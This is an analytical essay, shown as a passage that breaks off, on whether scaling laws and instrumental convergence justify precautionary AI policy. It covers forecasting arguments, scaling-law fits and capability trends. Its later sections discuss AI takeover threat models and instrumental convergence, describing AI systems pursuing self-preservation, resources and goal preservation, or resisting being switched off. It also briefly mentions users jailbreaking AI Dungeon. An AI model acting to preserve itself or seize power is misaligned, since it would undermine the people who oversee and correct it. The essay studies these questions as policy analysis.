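# Whether General Principles Without Detailed Forecasts Can Ground Precautionary AI Policy

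## The argument from general principles, and why it does without detailed forecasts

Proponents of the argument from general principles hold that a few broad regularities about artificial intelligence (AI) systems are well enough supported to justify government precautions on advanced AI now, even though nobody can predict which dangerous system will appear first, who will build it or when. Some opponents doubt the regularities themselves, some doubt that they extend to systems nobody has built yet, and others accept both but consider the recommended policies too burdensome.

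In this debate, a *general principle* is a regularity that supposedly holds across a wide class of systems, whatever their design. The argument relies mainly on two such principles. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers call the measure of that error the *loss*, and training aims to reduce it. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, so many systems with very different goals will pursue them. A *detailed forecast* is a prediction of a particular system, capability, date or chain of events. A *precautionary policy* is a measure against a serious possible harm, taken before anyone has proven the harm or knows its probability.

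### The argument in five steps

Proponents rarely lay the reasoning out in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A regularity holds. For example, models improve predictably as developers spend more computing power on them.
2. The regularity covers the AI systems that the policy would govern, including ones that do not exist yet.
3. If it covers them, serious harm is a real possibility.
4. A sensible decision rule requires action on real possibilities of serious harm, even without reliable probabilities.
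5. Therefore governments should adopt a certain policy.

The argument includes no dates, companies or named models, so a failed prediction for 2025 doesn't weaken it unless that prediction followed from the regularity the argument relies on.

The second step depends on a principle's *scope*, the range of systems and conditions over which someone has shown it to hold. Researchers establish regularities on the models they have, or prove them for simplified mathematical agents. The systems that worry people most lie outside that range, so applying a principle to them requires some further reason to think it still holds.

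*Real possibility* also needs a definition. It means an outcome with enough evidential support that precaution may take it into account, which puts it somewhere between "physics does not forbid it" and a measured probability. The exact point is hard to specify. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a different harm, the possible suffering of sentient AI systems. Under the precautionary principle that the paper examines, people should protect any AI whose probability of sentience passes a threshold, but they cannot apply the principle with confidence if they are unsure which side of the threshold a given system is on. The paper attributes this problem to *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model that would produce them. It also limits the principle to relatively low-cost measures,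 which would exclude a worldwide halt to AI development.

There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth, because "do something" does not specify what to do. Justifying a particular policy requires reason to think that it would reduce the harm and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Neither scaling laws nor instrumental convergence can provide that reason.

### Easy calls and hard calls

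Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the starkest current version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human minds, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. They want an international agreement to stop its development.

Their introduction separates easy calls, which predict an outcome that almost all paths lead to, from hard calls, which predict the path or the arrival time. Quirk quotes the passage in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book. Anyone can predict that a person will not win tomorrow's lottery, though nobody knows which numbers the person will pick or which will come up. Anyone can also predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can compute where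 each molecule will end up. In much of physics, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead" without knowing which path the world will take.

Yudkowsky and Soares class it as an easy call that artificial minds will exceed human ones, and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. They concede that how and when it would do so are hard calls. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical parallel for the uncertainty about timing. In 1939, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first worked out that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, drafted a warning to the United States government about nuclear weapons. He did not write that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, and he could not have known it.

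Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, was right about the general danger but wrong about a detail. It suggested that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft and might arrive in a port by boat, but aircraft dropped both bombs in August 1945. Szilard was relying on more than a hunch, though, because by 1939 physicists had split the uranium atom and measured the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. The case shows that a warning can be right and useful without a date, but not how often undated warnings turn out right, because people remember this letter for the bomb that followed and tend to forget warnings that failed.

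*If Anyone Builds It* does not treat the lack of a date as a reason to wait. Not knowing when a technology will come does not show that it is far off. Forecasters have misjudged the pace of AI more than once, so a government that insists on a date before acting may never act.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues from a general principle to a milder policy. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) starts from scaling laws, which he says have over a decade of evidence behind them. He wrote that if they continue for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

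That opening goes beyond a strict scaling law in two ways. Amodei describes the laws as predicting rising "general cognitive capabilities", while the fitted formulas concern loss. He also gives a rough date, so his version includes some forecasting. But it does not specify what form the harm will take, and he openly acknowledges what the argument lost by leaving this out.

Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons that could threaten millions, or might misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. It was less clear what form the risks would take, or how to test for them and reduce them. A law written then ran a high risk of imposing pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen the same thing happen with its own voluntary safety rules. Amodei thinks that if future models are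 held to a fixed list of requirements, items of little importance will very likely take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks will be missing from the list.

By his account, the general principle therefore supported only transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. By mid-2026 he thought the evidence had changed. Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most advanced systems pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he now asked for binding rules. He wanted a qualified third party to test models above a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated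 research that could speed up the other three. A government should be able to block a model that fails. Stricter controls, like those on nuclear materials, may become necessary later, but he does not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

Amodei's position is far from that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue directly from principle to prohibition. He uses the principle to justify gathering information, and waits for observed capabilities before he asks for restrictions. He is an interested party, since the rules he proposes would apply to his own company and its rivals, and what was "clear to Anthropic" in 2023 is his own recollection.

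### Where the critics attack

Reviewers of the book have mostly criticized the regularity. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the thesis an extraordinary claim that rests on "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Whatever its merits against the book, this objection applies much less to scaling laws, which rest on measurements. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, has answered them in a piece reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The title's charge of unfalsifiability matters for any coarse claim, because if no observation could count against a supposed regularity, nobody has tested it, however many observations agree with it. Kraus (2025) makes a milder criticism in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Unsettled premises are a serious problem for a book that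 claims near-certainty, but less so for someone who claims only a real possibility, because an open question leaves the possibility open too.

Another doubt is whether a pattern from one kind of mind carries over to another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution "trained" humans on one diet and produced creatures who prefer ice cream, a food that did not exist during the training. They think AI systems will likewise end up with preferences their makers did not choose, once the systems have options that training never offered. Quirk mostly accepts this but is not convinced that an AI will be creative enough to invent such options for itself.

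In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the notion of real possibility. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but note that governments have to prioritise and do not spend much effort on alien invasion. Anyone who asks for precaution without a credible probability therefore needs another reason to prioritise AI over alien invasion. Proponents would answer that the regularities provide one, since scaling laws are backed by a record of measurements and nothing similar exists for alien invasion. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that AI will become more capable, not that it will do serious harm.

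Some people who take superintelligence seriously criticize the decision rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades and superintelligence might change that. A rule based only on the harms of acting omits this possible benefit. Quirk reaches the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty. He accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and could defeat humanity, but he is less sure that they would choose to. He would not build them whether the probability were 10%, 50% or 90%. That reasoning holds only if no benefit of building them could outweigh a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is the assumption Bostrom's remark challenges.

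Uncertainty can also weaken the critics' case. Commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander noted that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would increase the risk. He accepted their rule of choosing policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that decision-makers favour investments that have value across scenarios, because waiting for experts to agree is not viable. Incident reporting probably passes that test, but a worldwide halt does not, because it would give up a great deal for nothing if the risk is negligible.

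### Why a coarse claim can be safer than a detailed one

Probability theory supports proponents in one respect, because adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more likely to come true and usually makes it less likely.

Take a scenario with ten details: a certain company trains a certain kind of model in a certain year, the model escapes through a certain weakness, and so on. Suppose that each detail has an 80% chance of being right and that the details are independent of one another. The chance that all ten are right is

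0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. A story in which every sentence is probable can be, as a whole, quite improbable. (Independence matters here. If the ten details always stood or fell together, the joint chance would be 80%.)

The same arithmetic shows that an outcome can be likely even when each route to it is unlikely. Suppose an outcome can come about by any one of ten independent routes, each with an 80% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is again about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. This is why Quirk thinks the fictional takeover story in the middle of the book does its thesis little good. The story is a hard call, and readers who find flaws in it may believe they have refuted the broader claim.

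Chess gives a cleaner case, because there the coarse prediction has a formula. The Elo system assigns each player a number based on past results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated 800 points higher than the opponent, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. That could mean 99 wins and a loss in a hundred games, or 98 wins and two draws.

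The formula doesn't refer to individual moves. A spectator can name the likely winner before the game starts but would almost never predict every move the winner makes. Suppose, generously, that the spectator could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time. Over a game of forty moves, they would guess the whole sequence right about once in a trillion games (0.5⁴⁰).

In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish to argue that a result can be easier to predict than the moves that produce it. This seems puzzling, because the rules of chess are fully known and the result follows from the moves. They answer that the rules fix a vast structure of possible games that no mind can survey in full, and that a stronger player knows more of that structure. When such a player makes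 a move that looks odd, it is sensible to suspect that the move is better than it looks and to lower one's hopes for the opponent. They extend this to AI in general, arguing that the smarter a system is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

### Where the inference gives out

In the lottery, we can count the paths. A draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 equally likely results, and one ticket matches one of them. Statistical physics provides a similar count for the ice cube, but nobody has anything comparable for AI. The claim that almost all paths lead to disaster requires some way of weighing the paths, and developers influence which systems emerge by training and testing them and discarding many that behave badly. This selection may work poorly, but that claim needs its own evidence. Quirk's complaint that the physics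 analogy hints at a "natural law" level of confidence seems right. The book itself records an easy call that failed. In 1972 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her plane broke apart in the air, though anyone would have predicted her death.

The calculation with ten routes has the same kind of weakness, since the routes may share a precondition. An AI with no inclination to defeat humanity would not try any of them. If the chance of such an inclination is 5%, the chance of disaster by any of the ten routes is 0.05 × 0.89, or about 4.5%, and a hundred more routes could not raise it above 5%. A long list of possible attacks therefore strengthens the case very little if the real disagreement is about what the system would want.

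Chess has other advantages that AI policy lacks. The Elo formula rests on thousands of observed games, all played under the same rules and from the same starting position. If the stronger player started without a queen, the ratings would no longer indicate who will win. Observers also know that Stockfish is trying to win. They may not know what an advanced AI is trying to do, and being sure that it will achieve its goal is not enough to show that the result will be harmful. Instrumental convergence is meant to supply the missing step, on the grounds that most goals would lead an AI to take the same dangerous intermediate actions. But there is no record of contests between humanity and superintelligence against which to test that claim.

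The conjunction rule also weakens the risk argument, because that argument depends on several claims all being true. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the subject, Bates combined uncertain conditional probabilities and reached a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, well below the error bars of 7% to 35% treated as reasonable in the contest. A critic can lower such an estimate by splitting the argument into more steps, if the probability of each step is not conditioned on the earlier ones being true. But an argument for a modest conclusion can still yield a substantial risk when the probabilities are multiplied correctly. If the regularity has an 80% chance of holding, an 80% chance of covering the systems in question, and a 10% chance of leading to serious harm if both are so, the product is 6.4%, a much higher risk than most people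 would accept from an aeroplane.

Coarse predictions can also be too vague to act on. In a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute, a speaker explained that there is a trade-off between precision and calibration. Calibration means that events to which someone gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and a forecaster can easily look well calibrated by saying 50% about everything. The prediction that some AI system will one day do serious harm is very likely to be right, but it is nearly useless to an official who has to decide what to require of which company by next spring.

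That official has no indication of the risk's timing, size or remedy. Timing affects the choice of measure even for people who have given up on exact dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that under the shortest credible timelines, with human-level AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, many of the preparations it describes may not mature in time, so it prioritizes actions that people can carry out quickly. It also ties different policies to different signals. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, while economic adjustment can wait until the economy is visibly changing. Size matters because a 1.6% risk and a near-certainty may both count as real possibilities, yet few people would accept the same sacrifices to avoid them. Amodei's account of 2023 best illustrates the missing remedy, since Anthropic was confident of the coarse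 claim but still could not say what a law should require developers to test.

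## Scaling laws: what they predict and what they leave open

Scaling laws are based on measurements of loss, which is not itself a policy concern. A policy argument has to connect more computation to lower loss, lower loss to better test scores, better scores to real-world ability, and ability to harm. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

### From computation to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible because most sentences can continue in several ways.

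Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a *power law*, falling by a constant factor with each doubling of model size, training data or computation, provided the other two are not limiting performance. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, lowered loss by about 5%, while the network's depth and width had little effect on it.

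Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and corrected the earlier estimate of how to divide computation between model size and training text. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size. They attributed part of the difference to the learning rate schedule, which sets how fast a model adjusts during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test their finding, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using as much computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla outperformed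 Gopher across a wide range of tests.

Their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a limited model, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The five constants E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to finished training runs. Computation enters through N and D, since a run takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

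The shape of this formula has held up better than its numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, at the research group Epoch AI, read 240 data points off the colours of a published chart and found that the published constants did not fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. The two sets of constants give these predictions for Chinchilla itself (N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion):

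| | Published constants (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Model penalty, A/N^a | 406.4/N^0.34 ≈ 0.083 | 482.01/N^0.3478 ≈ 0.082 |
| Data penalty, B/D^b | 410.7/D^0.28 ≈ 0.163 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 ≈ 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 2%, but the refit has a higher floor and less than half the data penalty. The original fit implies that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the computation, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.81 and the refit predicts 1.89. The refit's floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, so the original fit's prediction is roughly at that limit.

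Researchers can test the shape of the curve by fitting it to small runs and then training a larger model. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models of particle-physics data. The fit predicted the loss of five larger models to within 1%, though the largest used 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a language-model run with eight times the computation used in the fit matched the predicted curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found that its recommendations still held.

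*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 scaling-law papers and reported that differences in set-up and curve-fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that extrapolated better than Chinchilla's in most of its tests. Still, there is good evidence that, for a given model design and kind of data, more computation in the right proportions lowers loss by a predictable amount.

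### How much of a law it is

Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Real gases depart from that law at high pressure, and physicists know roughly where because they can derive the law from the motion of molecules. When scaling laws came into use, nobody had a comparable derivation to show where they might fail.

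Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. They offer one for the case in which data is the bottleneck. It uses two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predicted exponents matched measurements on two text collections, both tiny by the standards of commercial models. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare, and derives the scaling law through a chain of steps, each with its own assumption. The idea that power laws in the data cause the power law in loss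 is popular, but according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), it is unclear how far the simplified models used to study it represent natural language.

Scaling laws can also vary with architecture. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* shows that changing the architecture can alter the exponents, so that one design's advantage over another grows with scale. Anyone who extrapolates from today's exponents is assuming that nobody will find a better design.

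Kaplan and colleagues calculated that at around 10⁴ petaflop-days of computation (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), the first version of their law for computation would predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They concluded that the laws must break down by then, give or take a factor of ten. Two years later, Chinchilla used about 6,800 petaflop-days. By that time, Hoffmann's formula, which called for much more data, had replaced the two earlier laws. The coarse prediction that loss would keep falling was right, but anyone who had planned a training run around the original numbers would have trained the model on too little data.

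### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan and Amodei, described how loss can fall smoothly as models grow while specific abilities appear suddenly. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the answer right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion got it right 80% of the time. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can jump while the average hardly moves. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

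This weakens Amodei's inference from scaling laws to general capabilities. Average performance over many tasks does tend to rise as loss falls, as Ganguli and colleagues observed. But building a weapon or breaking into a network takes particular skills, and they warned that harmful skills might appear in large models with no sign of them in smaller ones. Developers can also miss abilities in a model they have already released. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that made it discuss any topic.

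Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly with scale *emergent*. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper that reported abilities in large models that smaller ones lacked. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in response that many of these jumps come from the scoring, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes. Suppose an answer has four digits, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts, so the score is p⁴. As p rises evenly through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.8% to 6%, 24% and 66%, which looks like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point for any pass mark, since the share of attempts above the mark can rise sharply while the underlying performance improves smoothly.

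Scoring probably does not explain every sudden gain in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain value, and that smoother scoring does not remove the turning point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found several continuous measures changing abruptly together, which a scoring threshold cannot easily explain. Another group thinks large models' advantage is mostly in learning a task from examples in the prompt.

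The dispute matters less for policy than one might expect, because harm often depends on crossing a threshold, even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. An intrusion into a power company, for example, either works or fails. But the work of Schaeffer and his co-authors suggests that evaluators who track the right underlying quantity may see a dangerous ability coming before any attempt succeeds.

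### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Recent studies disagree about how often that kind of tracking works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in set-up also affected the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another.

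Five months later Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported nearly the opposite. The team, from Apple, skipped loss and related accuracy directly to computation:

−ln Q = K/C^k.

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is training computation, and K and k are constants fitted separately for each test. Fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions missed by two percentage points on average over twelve benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

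Both results can be right. The Apple team trained its own models under controlled conditions, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and fitted the formula only to runs that already beat guessing by at least five points. That last condition matters because an official worried about a dangerous ability wants to know when it will first appear, and this method needs models that already show it. A factor of 6.7 is also fairly small in a field that plans in factors of ten.

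Other methods predict performance on a wider range of tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits the variety of scaling curves, and trains a neural network to extrapolate them. The network's average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Accuracy is still hard to predict because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this as one explanation for why researchers have so far failed to predict what the most advanced models will be able to do.

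Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how good a model could become with a given training budget, which is closer to what a regulator would ask. They used about 7,000 versions of models, including many that had been through *post-training*, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at each budget, then checked curves from older models against newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, the ability achievable with the same budget kept rising above the curve, so a threshold fixed to the old curve would have become outdated.

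### From test scores to work in the world

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, after which they no longer show which of two strong models is better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

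*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons of successive models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 had 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because METR was running short of tasks that the model could not do. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours.

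How fast the horizon doubles depends on where one starts counting. METR (2026) fitted three periods in January. Over two years, or 730 days, growth is 2 raised to the power of 730 divided by the doubling time:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 302 times |

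A model that can handle a one-hour task would reach 13 hours (less than two working days) on the slowest trend and 302 hours (about seven and a half working weeks) on the fastest. The trend is upward whichever of the three periods is used, but the projected task length varies by a factor of 23.

Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving doubled only about 0.6 times a year. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field studied.

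Critics doubt that the horizon measures what people take it to measure. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human comparison group was small and unrepresentative. He also cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: they are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that success half the time is a low bar, and that horizons at 80% success are much shorter. These objections show that a sixteen-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace a colleague for two days, but they do not show that the trend is flat.

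More direct evidence has come from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The real tasks were messier than METR's, and the horizons were far shorter. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If those data are representative, though they cover only a few months, the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work is widening.

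Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's tables, the leading score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching roughly 15 points a year. The scale has no natural zero, so the scores do not mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. Progress looks less alarming on the index than when measured by time horizons. Marcus cites an earlier chart of Naam's on which Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon caused alarm, was not far from the index's existing trend.

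Scaling laws are almost no help in the last step, predicting harm from ability. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful properties, such as toxic output, can grow along with useful ones. But whether a capable model does serious damage depends on who can use it, its safeguards, whether defenders gain as much as attackers, and, for loss of control, on what the model would try to do. The formula includes none of these factors, so the evidence has to come from tests of actual systems and from arguments about goals.

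### Whether the growth will continue

The Chinchilla formula describes *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Recent gains also come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Other gains come from letting a finished model use more computation on each question. Krajewski and colleagues studied a simple version of this, in which a model tries a programming problem several times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. Success rose predictably with the number of attempts, and it rose faster for models with more training.

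These methods weaken the link between pretraining and ability, which complicates legislation that sets thresholds in training computation. Developers also deliberately depart from Chinchilla's recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

Improving models through pretraining alone quickly takes far more computation, text and electricity. In Kaplan's scaling law, loss falls with the 0.05 power of computation, so halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Under Chinchilla's recipe, a run with ten thousand times Chinchilla's computation would need a hundred times its data, or 140 trillion tokens, and the supply of human-written text is limited. If a training run draws 100 megawatts, a run a hundred times larger that takes as long on equally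 efficient chips draws 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Scaling laws predict the loss for a given model size and dataset, but not whether anyone can afford the training run.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Part of his case is that reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to scale up as its share of the training bill grows. A tenfold increase raises the total bill by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. On this view, the rapid gains of recent years came partly from an inexpensive increase in reinforcement learning that developers can make only once.

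The main reply is that progress has sped up instead. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its findings. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR foresaw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that outsiders missed the acceleration because it is clear only when unreleased models are included. He thinks that within a year, AI systems could be improving their own successors, with each generation speeding up the next.

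METR acknowledged that the finding has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Fast progress in 2026 also does not refute a forecast about 2027 and later years.

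METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the speed-up, and estimates very roughly that 80% of it comes from using AI in Anthropic's own research. If so, the speed-up is poor evidence for scaling laws. It would instead reflect a different general principle, that AI speeds up the making of better AI, and the main data for that principle come from one company over about a year.

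## Instrumental convergence: what the arguments and theorems establish

Scaling laws don't describe what a capable system would try to do. For that, proponents rely on instrumental convergence, the other main principle in their argument. The case for it began with informal reasoning about goals, followed by mathematical proofs and, more recently, experiments on trained systems. Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute what follows from them.

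### The thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to model their own workings, improve themselves and turn their goals into precise numerical preferences. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a careful designer might still prevent them.

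Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis in its usual form in 2012. He wrote that some means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples include survival, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The goal of fetching coffee gives a robot a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no fear of death.

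Bostrom paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Without it, one could hope that a superintelligent system would be wise enough to want good things. One objection is that a system better than humans at everything would also be better at ethical reasoning. That may well be true, but a person can understand exactly why theft is wrong and still steal, and the thesis is about what an agent wants, not how well it reasons about ethics.

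The orthogonality thesis holds only that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible. It leaves open how often any real training process would produce one, so an argument that AI systems will probably have bad goals also needs evidence about training.

### Three claims under one name

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often run together:

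- The *usefulness claim*: some means would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
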